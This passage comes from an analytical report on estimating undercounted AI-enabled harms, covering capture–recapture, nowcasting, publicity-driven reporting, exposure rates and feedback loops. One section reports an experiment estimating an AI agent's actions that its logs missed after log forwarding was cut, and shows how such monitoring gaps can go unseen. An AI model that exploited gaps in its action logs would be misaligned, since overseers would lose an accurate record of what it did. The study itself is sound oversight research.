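θ is 1 if the lists are independent and higher if they share more cases than they would by chance. Two lists can't reveal θ, so Lum and Ball borrowed values from studies of killings in Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria, each of which had at least three lists. They applied these values to a BJS estimate of 7,427 killings by US police over eight years, and the total rose to about 10,000. In 26 states, one of BJS's two lists had relied solely on the media. HRDAG's *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths* had already warned that victims who attract press attention were likely to be on both lists.

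Feldman and colleagues used the highest value that Lum and Ball reported, equivalent to a θ of about 2.5. This raised their estimate only from 1,166 to 1,233, because The Counted had already found nearly all the deaths. But they couldn't examine the deaths it missed, and they suspected that local news might overlook some in rural areas. In their *Correction* (2017), they note that Lum and Ball's total averages 1,250 deaths a year, somewhat more than their own estimate.

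In the invented example of 1,000 incidents, using a borrowed θ of 2.5 would have raised the estimate only from 144 to about 230. Reaching the true total would have required a θ of about 16.

Capture–recapture can also change a comparison between groups. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) examines amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, among US military personnel at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. Recorded cases gave annual rates of 0.57 per 100,000 for those who deployed and 0.38 for those who didn't, a ratio of 1.5. After correction for missing cases, the rates were 0.76 and 0.44, a ratio of 1.7. However, estimates of the number of cases among deployed personnel ranged from 40 to 53 across six methods.

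### Modern slavery in the UK

Hidden crimes are harder to count because no list of them is close to complete. The UK's National Crime Agency identified 2,744 potential victims of human trafficking in its assessment for 2013. Silverman (2014), in *Modern Slavery*, used the overlaps between the agency's sources to estimate how many victims it had missed. *Modern Slavery and Multiple Systems Estimation* (Silverman, 2014) names police forces, the Home Office, the Border Force and charities among the bodies that supply the UK's official data on potential victims.

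Silverman used six lists to estimate that there were 10,000 to 13,000 victims of modern slavery, roughly four to five times the number on record. The government published the figure as part of the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015. Silverman called the findings tentative because the assumptions behind them were hard to verify.

One difficulty is choosing a model. Six lists form 15 pairs, and a log-linear model can include or omit a link for each pair, so there are 32,768 possible models even without links among three or more lists. Silverman's later reanalysis, *Multiple-systems analysis for the quantification of modern slavery*, found that a small proportion of the possible models gave rather different answers, and that other ways of choosing a model might select one of those. *On the Unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, by Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues, argues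 that the method is unreliable for estimating the number of victims in the UK.

Such lists could depend on each other. Police who find a victim may contact a charity, so the two lists share more cases and the estimate falls. A charity may keep a victim's name from the authorities for fear that the victim will be deported, so the lists share fewer cases and the estimate rises. The true number of victims is very likely well above 2,744, but the range of 10,000 to 13,000 looks too narrow given how much the estimate depends on the model.

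### Has anyone tried this on AI harms?

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a capture–recapture estimate of AI-enabled harm. Mengesha and colleagues cite an epidemiology paper about the method, but they use incident databases only to set a minimum. Allmendinger and colleagues did much of the matching that an estimate would require, but they used the results to study company filings. The political scientists Cullen Hendrix and Idean Salehyan have already proposed using the method on underreported events, as the Strauss Center's *No News Is Good News* describes.

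The closest work on AI estimates missing actions rather than missing harms. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested whether capture–recapture could estimate how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from its logs. Each run replayed recorded agent sessions with 316 to 353 actions in total. Partway through, Theodoro shut down the two programs that forwarded the log records, so both logs lost entries at the same time. A separate ledger kept the true count.

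With only those two logs, the 95% interval contained the true count in just 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by 54 actions on average. Theodoro then added a record of what the agent had changed by the end of the run, which didn't depend on the forwarding programs. The interval now contained the truth in 269 of the 277 runs. (Another 23 runs had technical problems, and Theodoro left them out.)

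The two logs resemble two incident databases compiled from the same newspapers. The experiment supports looking for a different kind of source before adding another similar one, but it also shows how easily the method can fail. In an earlier simulation, Theodoro raised the loss of log entries by a fifth for actions that couldn't appear in the end-of-run record. The share of intervals containing the true count fell from about 95% to 19%, but the intervals were barely wider, so the failure wasn't visible in the output.

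### Which lists to pair

A first attempt should cover one harm, one country and one period. Fraud in which a caller poses as a relative would be a good candidate, because several organizations hear from victims for different reasons.

| List | Whom it could include | Why it might share too many cases with another list |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to banks and insurers | People who want their money back, with or without press coverage | Bank staff may send customers to the police or a helpline |
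| Calls to a victim helpline | People who want advice or support, including some who avoid the police | Helpline staff may send callers to a lawyer or their bank |
| Court records | People with a lawyer and someone to sue | Lawsuits attract reporters, and news stories attract more lawsuits |

Bank claims and helpline calls are probably the best pair of lists for estimating this fraud. Court records would make a useful third list. The AI Litigation Database, which Dixon and Frase include in their survey of databases, could be a starting point. Pairing court records only with news reports would be a poor choice because the same well-known cases would appear in both.

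The helpline should ask callers who sent them. Suppose that 5 of the 12 people on both lists in the first example called only because their bank told them to. Without those five, the helpline has 35 cases and shares 7 with the bank, so the estimate rises from 200 to 300.

Each list should include every fraud of this type, because some victims never suspect AI. Researchers could estimate the total number of such frauds, then examine any available recordings to see how many callers used a cloned voice.

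The OECD plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and open submissions to its monitor. It should record every source that reported each incident, including those that reported it after it was added. Without that record, nobody could use the monitor to measure how much the sources overlap.

The money lost in missing cases also needs its own estimate. If victims report large losses more often than small ones, multiplying the number of missing frauds by the average recorded loss will give too high a total. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) handles a similar problem by estimating both the number of unrecorded incidents and the number of deaths in them.

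### Matching cases without exposing victims

Names make matching easier, but a helpline can't give its callers' names to a bank. Allmendinger and colleagues replaced private individuals' names with a placeholder in the dataset they released. This protects people but makes the entries harder to match to another list.

Each organization could instead use the same formula and a shared secret key to turn each victim's details, such as name and date of birth, into a code. An independent party without the key would compare the codes, report how many cases appeared on each list and on both, and then delete the codes. The key is essential because, without one, anyone could run the formula on every name and birthday in a public directory and look for matches.

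A spelling difference produces a completely different code, so "Catherine" at the bank and "Katherine" at the helpline wouldn't match. The organizations should standardize the details first and create several codes per person, for example one from the name and birth date and another from the phone number. They should also check the matches by hand for a small group of consenting victims. If the codes find only 9 of every 12 true matches, the researchers can correct m before calculating the total. The researchers should take care when publishing small overlaps, because a count of one in a small town could identify someone.

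The helpline should ask callers for permission, and some will refuse. Refusals won't bias the estimate if they are unrelated to whether a caller is on the bank's list. If a quarter of the 40 callers refuse, including a quarter of the 12 shared ones, the helpline is left with 30 callers and 9 matches, and the estimate is still 200. But if most of those who refuse were also too afraid to contact their bank, too large a share of the remaining callers will be on the bank's list, and the estimate will be too low.

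## Separating a change in harm from a change in reporting

An analyst can sometimes tell whether a harm is growing without knowing how many cases the records miss. If the records miss the same share every year, they still show the right trend, but it is hard to find out whether that share has changed.

### When the bias cancels

A year's recorded count, C, is the number of harms, N, times the recording probability, p. Dividing the second year's count by the first year's gives:

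C₂ ÷ C₁ = (N₂ ÷ N₁) × (p₂ ÷ p₁)

Suppose harms rise from 10,000 one year to 15,000 the next. If 2% are recorded in both years, the count rises from 200 to 300, which correctly shows a 50% increase even though 98% of the harms are missing. If the share recorded also rises, from 2% to 3%, the count reaches 450 and harm appears to have more than doubled.

The bias cancels only in ratios. In the first case the records show 100 additional harms, when there were really 5,000.

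A new reporting form, a new law or a wave of press interest changes the probability that a harm is recorded. A single company can also change it, as Amazon did with the CyberTipline's AI-linked reports. An analyst who can't measure the change may still be able to put an upper bound on it. If a count has tripled and the recording probability can't plausibly have more than doubled, harm rose by at least 50%. If the recording probability could have tripled too, the count doesn't show that harm rose.

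Researchers can sometimes make a fairer comparison by counting only the cases that both the old and new reporting rules cover, such as crashes that put someone in the hospital. An agency that introduces a new form can also keep using the old one alongside it for a few months. If the old form yields 200 cases and the new one 300, dividing later counts by 1.5 makes them roughly comparable with earlier ones.

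### More harm from safer systems

Even a real rise in harm doesn't show that a system has become more dangerous, because people may be using it more. Harm is exposure, E, times harm per exposure, h, so the ratio of two counts has three parts:

C₂ ÷ C₁ = (E₂ ÷ E₁) × (h₂ ÷ h₁) × (p₂ ÷ p₁)

Suppose people have a million conversations with a medical chatbot in one year, and 1,000 of them lead to harm. The next year they have four million, and 2,000 lead to harm. The number of harmful conversations has doubled, but the risk per conversation has halved. A hospital treating the victims would care about the total, while someone deciding whether to use the chatbot would care more about the risk per conversation.

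Santoro, who advised the project behind Mengesha and colleagues' framework, describes how hard it is to choose a measure of exposure in medicine. The measure could be the number of outputs the software produces, decisions clinicians make with its help, or patient visits during which it is running. The choice can change the trend as well as the rate. If a hospital's software starts producing twice as many background alerts per patient, harm per output halves even though patients are harmed just as often.

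Miles driven is a more natural measure for driverless cars. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 relevant crashes in NHTSA's data for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimate that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.5.

The 2025 mileage is partly guesswork because the industry's published total stops in May. The researchers extrapolated the rest from Waymo's announcements, using the average of two estimates of Waymo's market share, 49% and 68%. The 2025 rate would be about 7.5 crashes per million miles with a 68% share and about 4.4 with a 49% share, both well below 9.4.

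Crashes also became less likely to be recorded, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes in June 2025. At the 2024 rate, there would have been about 1,760 crashes in 2025. To explain the whole decline, the new rule would need to have kept about 740 of them out of the data in half a year. That seems too many, but the rule could explain part of the decline.

### The monitoring-question method

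Mengesha and colleagues begin each analysis with a "monitoring question", which has four parts. In their main example, on chatbots and self-harm, the parts are:

- Subject: conversations between US users and chatbots
- Opportunity: the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm
- Risk event: the chatbot encourages these thoughts or acts, or fails to discourage them
- Timeframe: a calendar year, here 2024 compared with 2025

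Writing the question down prevents the analyst from counting teenagers in one year and all users in the next. It also makes clear what the answer leaves out.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for both periods. The best evidence is a direct count from an authoritative source, such as crash filings. If there isn't one, the analyst combines partial sources, such as surveys and company figures. If that isn't possible either, the analyst asks experts for a plausible range or, as a last resort, abstains. The verdict is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates.

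| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If the analyst can't establish one of the trends, the verdict is "unclassifiable". Driverless cars count as "mitigating", a label that could mislead a reader who doesn't know that crashes nearly doubled.

### Chatbots and self-harm

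No source counts the conversations in this monitoring question, so the researchers built an estimate in three steps.

They first estimated how many Americans use chatbots each week, based on ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic to AI services and the share of its users who are American. Their estimate rises from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They then assumed 0.15% of these users have relevant conversations each week, which is OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT. Finally, they assumed chatbots gave an undesired response in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

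| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with an undesired response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | down 44% |

The paper gives the change in harm per exposure as "3/1.7 = 0.55", which inverts the division. Dividing 1.7 by 3 gives about 0.57 (0.56 without rounding the 1.7), so the paper's conclusion of "mitigating" still holds. "Harm" here means a bad response, and most of these conversations presumably didn't end in an injury.

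The data on users explain almost none of the fall from 60% to 33%. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses, so dividing harm by exposure gives that same share. The 2024 figure is 60% because they assumed 60%. The 2025 figure is an average of 60%, 20% and 8%, weighted by the number of conversations in each period. If the 0.15% were ten times too high in both years, both totals would be ten times too high, but harm per exposure would be the same.

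### Are the borrowed figures good enough?

The assumed shares come mostly from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, which it had chosen because they were likely to go wrong. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave the desired response 77% of the time, and the October version 91%. OpenAI warned that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

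The totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are therefore probably far too high. If chatbots failed in 60% of difficult conversations but only 6% of typical ones, they would have given about 240,000 bad responses in 2024.

The trend could still be right if failures in ordinary conversations fell in the same proportion. The October update offers some support for this, since OpenAI estimates that undesired responses in real use fell by 65%, close to the assumed drop from 20% to 8%. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports two other self-harm tests in which errors fell by about 45%. According to the addendum, OpenAI built these tests around cases its existing models were handling badly. That gives newer models an advantage, much as patients picked on their worst day tend to look better a week later.

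The evidence for the earlier improvement is weaker. Mengesha and colleagues had no data on models older than GPT-4o, so the 60% for early 2024 is a guess. Their shares also imply that the October model gave 87% fewer bad responses than GPT-4o, while the clinicians who compared the two for OpenAI found 52% fewer. With the clinicians' figure, the 2025 average would be between 42% and 49%, depending on how good the August model was. Harm per exposure would then have fallen by 19–29% instead of 44%.

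Other companies' chatbots may not have improved as much as ChatGPT. If they hadn't improved at all, the 2025 average would be about 42%, even with the original figures for ChatGPT. An average could also hide a worsening problem among teenagers, who feature in most of the well-known suicide cases and often use character-based chatbots.

None of these corrections reverses the trend on its own. The typical chatbot probably handled these conversations better in 2025 than in 2024, but the 44% figure is a rough guess. Anyone repeating the exercise for 2026 would need results from the same test for both years, because OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable.

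### What the 58.6% means

Mengesha and colleagues weight their verdict on chatbots as 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating. The mitigating weight is lower than the probability their own model gives that harm per exposure fell while exposure rose, although the two look like the same quantity.

For each estimate, the analyst chooses an uncertainty factor, u. The model assigns a 95% chance that the true value lies between the estimate divided by u and the estimate multiplied by u. The researchers chose 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, so the 95% range for harm in 2025 is 2 million to 8 million. A computer repeatedly draws random values for harm and exposure in both years and classifies each draw.

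With these inputs, about 82% of draws are mitigating, 14% are escalating and 4% show too little change to classify. The method then makes a further deduction for doubt about the direction, subtracting the 14% from the 82% and dividing only the difference, a little under 70%, among the verdicts. The rest is counted as unclassifiable. Mitigating gets most of the difference, so its share falls from 82% to about 59%.

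The result depends heavily on the uncertainty factor for harm, which the researchers describe as a rough estimate. A factor of 1.5 would give mitigating a weight of about 79%, and a factor of 3 would give it about 39%. Reporting the weight to a tenth of a percentage point suggests much more precision than a rough estimate can support.

The model also samples harm and exposure independently, although the researchers calculated one from the other. An error in the number of users would affect both equally and cancel, so the model overstates the uncertainty from this source. But it does not account for a test that consistently favors newer AI models. The weight is best treated as a summary of the analyst's confidence.

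### Two questions without an answer

The same method failed for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. To find out how many attacked firms suffered data breaches, the researchers used two annual reports from Verizon, a telecommunications company that collects breach data from many organizations. From the first report to the second, breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300.

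Most of the sector's breaches, 648 in the first report and 892 in the second, were at firms of unknown size. If large firms accounted for the same share of those breaches in both periods, and that share was more than about 27%, breaches at large firms rose instead of falling. No source separated the attacks that used AI from those that didn't. The researchers assumed that practically all sophisticated attacks now use AI, so they were in effect studying cyberattacks in general.

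Exposure was even harder to estimate, because it should include attacks that failed. About 87% of the large firms' recorded incidents were breaches in the first period, and about 96% in the second. Attackers surely don't succeed that often. Firms probably deal with failed attacks themselves, so Verizon never hears of them.

Complaints to the FBI about all investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. There was no count of AI-related complaints for 2024, so the data doesn't show how much of the rise came from deepfake scams. The researchers considered multiplying complaints by about 20 to allow for victims who don't report, but that would raise both years by the same factor and leave the trend unchanged.

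They also couldn't find out how many Americans had encountered such a scam. Security companies report large increases in deepfakes, including a 1,300% rise in attempted fraud at call centers, but none of these figures measures scams aimed at the public. The number of American adults online is easy to find, at about 249 million, but it has barely changed. Using it to measure exposure would make harm per exposure rise whenever complaints rose, even if scammers had approached ten times as many people.

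Mengesha and colleagues suspect that exposure to deepfake scams grew faster than losses, which would make the verdict "mitigating", but they classify neither case. Their caution seems right, because criminals don't disclose their failed attempts, whereas drivers and chatbot companies leave records of ordinary use.

### Why last year's figure keeps growing

The latest year in a dataset is usually the least complete. Chainalysis keeps finding scam addresses long after victims have paid and adds those payments to its totals for earlier years.

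In February 2025 Chainalysis put scam revenue for 2024 at $9.9 billion. By January 2026 it had raised that figure to $12 billion and published a first figure of $14 billion for 2025, according to a Chainalysis article republished by Asia Times. The increase from 2024 to 2025 is about 41% using the original 2024 figure and about 17% using the revised one.

| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
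| First figure with first figure | $9.9 billion | $14 billion | 41% |
| Revised figure with first figure | $12 billion | $14 billion | 17% |
| Revised figure with projection | $12 billion | $17 billion | 42% |

PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* uses the second comparison in its headline. This probably understates the increase, because the 2024 total has had an extra year to grow. The same kind of comparison had made scam revenue appear to fall in 2024, and Chainalysis warned at the time that 2024 would probably turn out to be a record year.

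Comparing each year's first figure is fairer, provided Chainalysis finds addresses equally quickly each year, but it may have found them faster for 2025. It had recently begun adding addresses that it suspected belonged to criminals, even when it couldn't document the link. It had also just bought Alterya, a fraud-detection company, and expected its data to improve as a result. If it caught more of the 2025 scams early, 41% is too high. True growth was probably between 17% and 41%.

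The $17 billion in the third comparison is a projection based on how much earlier totals grew, so it does not independently support the 41%. But Tom's Hardware reported it as the amount stolen in 2025. Such projections can be far off. Chainalysis's estimates of all illicit cryptocurrency activity had grown by an average of 25% from one annual report to the next, but its estimate for 2023 grew by 90%, from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion.

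The average scam payment also rose, from $782 to $2,764. If that average covers all payments in the totals, the number of payments fell by about two-thirds in a year of record revenue. Scammers may have switched to fewer, larger payments, or Chainalysis may have started finding a different kind of scam.

### Estimating reports that haven't arrived

Epidemiologists face the same problem during an outbreak, when recent infections are still working their way through clinics and laboratories. They adjust for it with a method called nowcasting, which estimates how many recent cases will eventually be reported. The basic calculation is:

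estimated cases = cases recorded so far ÷ share normally recorded by this point

The table applies this to invented data on AI incidents, with all counts taken on June 30.

| Month of incident | Recorded so far | Share normally recorded by now | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 95 | 95% | 100 |
| March | 84 | 80% | 105 |
| May | 55 | 50% | 110 |
| June | 23 | 20% | 115 |

Incidents are rising slowly, although the recorded counts seem to show a sharp fall. But the June estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only 23 recorded cases. Chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 70 to 160.

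Analysts have to estimate the shares from older incidents whose reports have had time to arrive. Every June incident recorded by June 30 took less than a month to appear, so analysts who measured delays in recent data would conclude that reporting is always quick.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) applies nowcasting to 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports from the AI Incident Database. It estimates the distribution of reporting delays and reconstructs the number of incidents by the date they happened. It also uses Google Trends, which measures interest in search terms, to separate changes in public attention from changes in risk. This adjustment could remove part of a real increase in risk, because people also search more when a harm becomes more common.

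Nowcasting overestimates incidents if reporting speeds up without the analyst noticing. If databases now pick up 40% of incidents within the month instead of 20%, the June estimate should be about 58, half the figure in the table. Even when it works, nowcasting estimates only how many incidents will eventually be recorded, so it leaves out those that never are.

A simpler precaution is to wait for late reports. When Mengesha and colleagues' software automatically selects the two most recent periods, it leaves a three-month gap for this purpose. That may be enough for a viral chatbot conversation, but not for a wrongful arrest that takes years to surface.

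### When publicity produces reports

Publicity can bring in reports that people would otherwise never have made. Drug-safety researchers call this stimulated reporting, or notoriety bias.

MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, studied a case in New Zealand. In 2017, the government's drug-buying agency switched 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. Over the next year, newspapers and then television covered patients who blamed the new version for side effects.

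| Period | Average reports of side effects per month |
|---|---|
| Before the coverage | 6 |
| During the newspaper coverage | 25.5 |
| During the television coverage | 79 |

Reports mentioning suicidal thoughts rose from 0.4 per month before any coverage to 24 per month during the television coverage. They then fell back to about their original level, although patients were still taking the same drug.

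The coverage may have led more patients to report symptoms they already had. MacKrill and colleagues think it also caused symptoms through the nocebo effect, in which people feel worse because they expect to. If so, publicity raised both the amount of harm and the probability that it was recorded, and report counts can't show how much each contributed.

Attention doesn't always have such a sudden effect. *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?* (Segec, Slattery and colleagues, 2020) studied 11 drugs that European regulators had added to a list for extra monitoring. None had a significant immediate jump in reports, but reporting rose gradually afterwards. An official list probably reaches far fewer patients than the evening news.

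Publicity about one product can also increase reports about similar ones. *Review of Statistical Methodologies for Detecting Drug–Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting Systems* calls this the ripple effect. A lawsuit over one company's chatbot could prompt families to report harm from another's. The review also describes the Weber effect, in which reports about a new drug tend to rise for its first two years on the market and then decline. If AI products follow a similar pattern, a drop in reports during a chatbot's third year wouldn't show that it had become safer.

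Incident dates can help identify stimulated reporting. Suppose a lawsuit over a suicide linked to a chatbot makes national news in August, and ten more families report similar deaths in September. If eight of those deaths happened before August, the publicity led families to report them but can't have caused them. Counting by date of report would show a surge in September, while counting by date of death would place most of the cases in earlier months.

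Another check is to look at a similar harm that the news didn't mention. MacKrill and colleagues did this with side effects that had been about as common in earlier reports as the ones in the news. Reports of dizziness, which the television stories didn't mention, still rose from 0.2 to 7 a month, perhaps because people who reported one symptom listed their others too. An analyst who used dizziness to measure the underlying trend would have mistaken part of the publicity effect for a real increase in side effects. For chatbots and suicide, a better comparison would be a harm that different people report to a different organization.

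## Setting priorities when some harms are better counted than others

Insurers have to set prices and regulators have to assign staff before anyone has corrected the counts of AI-enabled harms for observability bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. It also notes that systematic data on the prevalence and severity of AI-enabled scams, blackmail and fake intimate images remains limited.

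In the meantime, people use the counts they have. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) charts the OECD monitor's records under the title "Monthly media reports of AI incidents show an overall rise". The title is accurate, but a reader who skips the words "media reports" will think the chart shows a rise in harm.

### An accident rate for AI insurance

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a plan for an AI insurance market led by the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, tries to build an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. It divides an index of incidents by an index of usage.

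The incident index averages four series: generative-AI cases in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits over generative AI, and separate disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, such as banned accounts and reports to NCMEC. The usage index combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, the volume of text that models process, and business spending on AI models, which has double weight. Each series is set to 1 in 2023 if its data goes back that far. By 2025 the incident index was 3.77 and the usage index was 19.26. The ratio of incidents to usage was about 0.20, a fall of 80% in two years.

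The proposal presents this as directional rather than definitive evidence that AI is becoming more reliable per use. When the researchers removed one series at a time, the ratio still ended at 11% to 31% of its 2023 level. When they removed two at a time, the ratio fell in 44 of the 45 combinations, and the exception had very little data for 2023.

This test would catch one odd series, but not a bias that several series share. If all of them miss a growing share of incidents, as the proposal says may be true of the AI Incident Database, the real decline in incidents per use is smaller than 80%. Missed incidents could explain the whole decline only if the share recorded also fell by 80%, for example from 10% to 2%, which seems too much for two years. If the share fell from 10% to 5%, incidents per use fell by about 61%.

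The full index fell by an average of 56% a year, but the decline is much smaller when both figures come from the same company. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%. If OpenAI looked harder for violations over that period, its figures understate the improvement.

Under the proposal, premiums would follow a customer's AI usage. Suppose an insurer charges $100 per unit of usage and cuts the price to $20 because the index fell by 80%. If the risk per use fell by only 61%, the price should have been $39, and the insurer is collecting about half of what it needs.

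Rising severity could make the mistake worse. The proposal points out that the worst incidents have gone from an invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful death suits in 2025. If incidents per use fall by 80% while the average loss rises tenfold, the expected loss per use doubles.

An insurer would eventually notice such errors because its customers file claims. Harms in sectors with little reporting don't produce claims for a regulator, so one who used the same index to set priorities might never notice the errors. According to the proposal, public databases often include diffuse harms "of no interest to insurers", since nobody can sue over them. An insurer can reasonably leave those harms out of a price, but they may be the ones that most need a regulator's attention.

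### Do experts see past the headlines?

An expert panel can at least consider harms that leave no records. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own.

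For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity that the risk might reach over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. These five risks had the most severe ratings, assuming governments and companies take no new measures.

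| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe within five years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) |

The list differs greatly from a ranking by recorded incidents. It omits fraud, which has some of the best records of any AI-enabled harm, and includes power centralization, which would be hard to log even once in an incident database. So the experts weren't simply repeating the counts. They were also answering a different question, since incident counts describe past harm.

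There are some signs that publicity affected the experts anyway. When all of them picked their top three concerns from the full list, overreliance on AI came eighth, though those with relevant knowledge had ranked it only twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may have come to mind more easily, or that the severity scale left out something the experts cared about. The first explanation seems plausible, since stories about people who became attached to chatbots were in the news at the time.

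The severity scale may also have favored sudden harms. Saeri and colleagues say its thresholds were probably easier to picture for security risks than for gradual social change. News-based databases have much the same bias. The study's panel was also 79% European or North American, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

Repeated rounds can clear up misunderstandings, but they can't remove an error that everyone shares. If all 272 experts had read about deepfakes and none had read about errors in medical notes, three rounds would have brought their answers closer together without correcting them. The panel rated hotels and restaurants among the less vulnerable sectors, which the study attributes to lower use of AI. That may well be the reason, but an expert who has heard of no hotel cleaners losing shifts because of a faulty scheduling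 program can't tell whether it never happens or nobody records it.

Expert rankings are most useful for harms that haven't happened yet, because there is nothing to count. They are a weak substitute for measurement when harms are already occurring in sectors that rarely report them. Researchers could test how weak by asking a panel to estimate a number that is about to be measured, such as the share of AI-drafted medical notes with a serious error, and comparing the estimate with the result.

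### Attention that feeds on its own records

A skewed count can also make the next count more skewed. Suppose an agency starts with 50 inspectors in each of two sectors, then divides the 100 inspectors each year in proportion to the previous year's recorded cases. Every inspector finds 11 cases a year in the first sector and 10 in the second, because harm is slightly more common in the first. After ten years the first sector has 72 of the inspectors, and after thirty it has 95. By then the agency records 19 times as many cases in the first sector as in the second, although each inspector there finds only 10% more.

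The best-known research on this loop concerns predictive policing, in which software uses crime records to recommend where police should patrol. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac applied an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor, to drug crime records from Oakland, California. For comparison, they estimated drug use without police data by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matched the city's demographics.

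By that estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland. But two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and found that it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups.

In that test, extra patrols didn't produce extra records, so it showed only that the algorithm reproduced an existing bias. Lum and Isaac then added feedback by increasing observed crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent police and including those crimes in the next day's data. The algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that crime was concentrated in the places it had already targeted.

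The 20% was an assumption, and so was the idea that people commit drug crimes where they live. HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary by one of the researchers, says that Oakland hadn't used the algorithm this way. Evidence from real deployments is scarce. The Markup (2021) reported that there had been few independent reviews of such software because its makers hadn't released their raw data.

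### How a 1-point difference takes every patrol

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses an urn to model the feedback mathematically. One officer covers two areas, and the urn holds red balls for the first and black balls for the second. Each day someone draws a ball, the officer goes to the matching area, and the ball goes back. If the officer finds a crime, the urn gets an extra ball of that color. The mix of colors therefore represents how crime appears to be divided between the two areas, based on the records.

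If crime is equally common in both areas, the mix of balls settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and on luck, so no one can ever tell from the records that the areas have equal crime rates. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one area and an 11% chance in the other, the second area eventually gets all the patrols.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model on Oakland data. The two areas with the most recorded incidents had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, so the first should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but the model assigned it 100%.

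Reports from residents help a great deal because they arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. If residents' reports and officers' discoveries count equally, the paper's formula gives the first area about 60% of the patrols, which is still slightly wrong. This estimate assumes that residents report crime equally well in both areas.

The proposed remedy is to discount records from heavily watched places. Suppose two areas have equal crime and 90% of patrols go to the first. Of every 100 crimes officers discover, 90 will be in the first area. If the analyst randomly discards 90% of the first area's records and 10% of the second's, nine remain from each, matching the equal crime in the two areas. When Ensign and colleagues applied this correction to PredPol's algorithm, its forecasts fluctuated around the right share instead of swinging widely and missing it.

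The loop doesn't always grow steadily. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which simulated policing in Baltimore, found that the amplification could subside and later intensify, and that it differed between algorithms. Nobody seems to have measured the equivalent loop for AI incidents. It could be weak, for example if editors tire of a familiar subject and assign reporters to other stories.

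Analysts can use Ensign and colleagues' correction only if they know how much attention each place received. A regulator can log inspection hours by sector, and an AI company can log how many accounts it reviewed. No such log exists for journalists, so users of news-based databases can't make this correction. The correction also doesn't work for a sector that nobody inspects, since there are no records to reweight.

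### Ranking by bounds

An analyst often can't say what share of harms a source records but can give a plausible range. The invented sectors A, B and C had 6,000, 1,000 and 30 records. Dividing each count by the highest and lowest plausible shares gives a range for the number of harms in that sector.

| Sector | Records | Recording probability | Possible harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 40–80% | 7,500–15,000 |
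| B | 1,000 | 1–5% | 20,000–100,000 |
| C | 30 | 0.05–1% | 3,000–60,000 |

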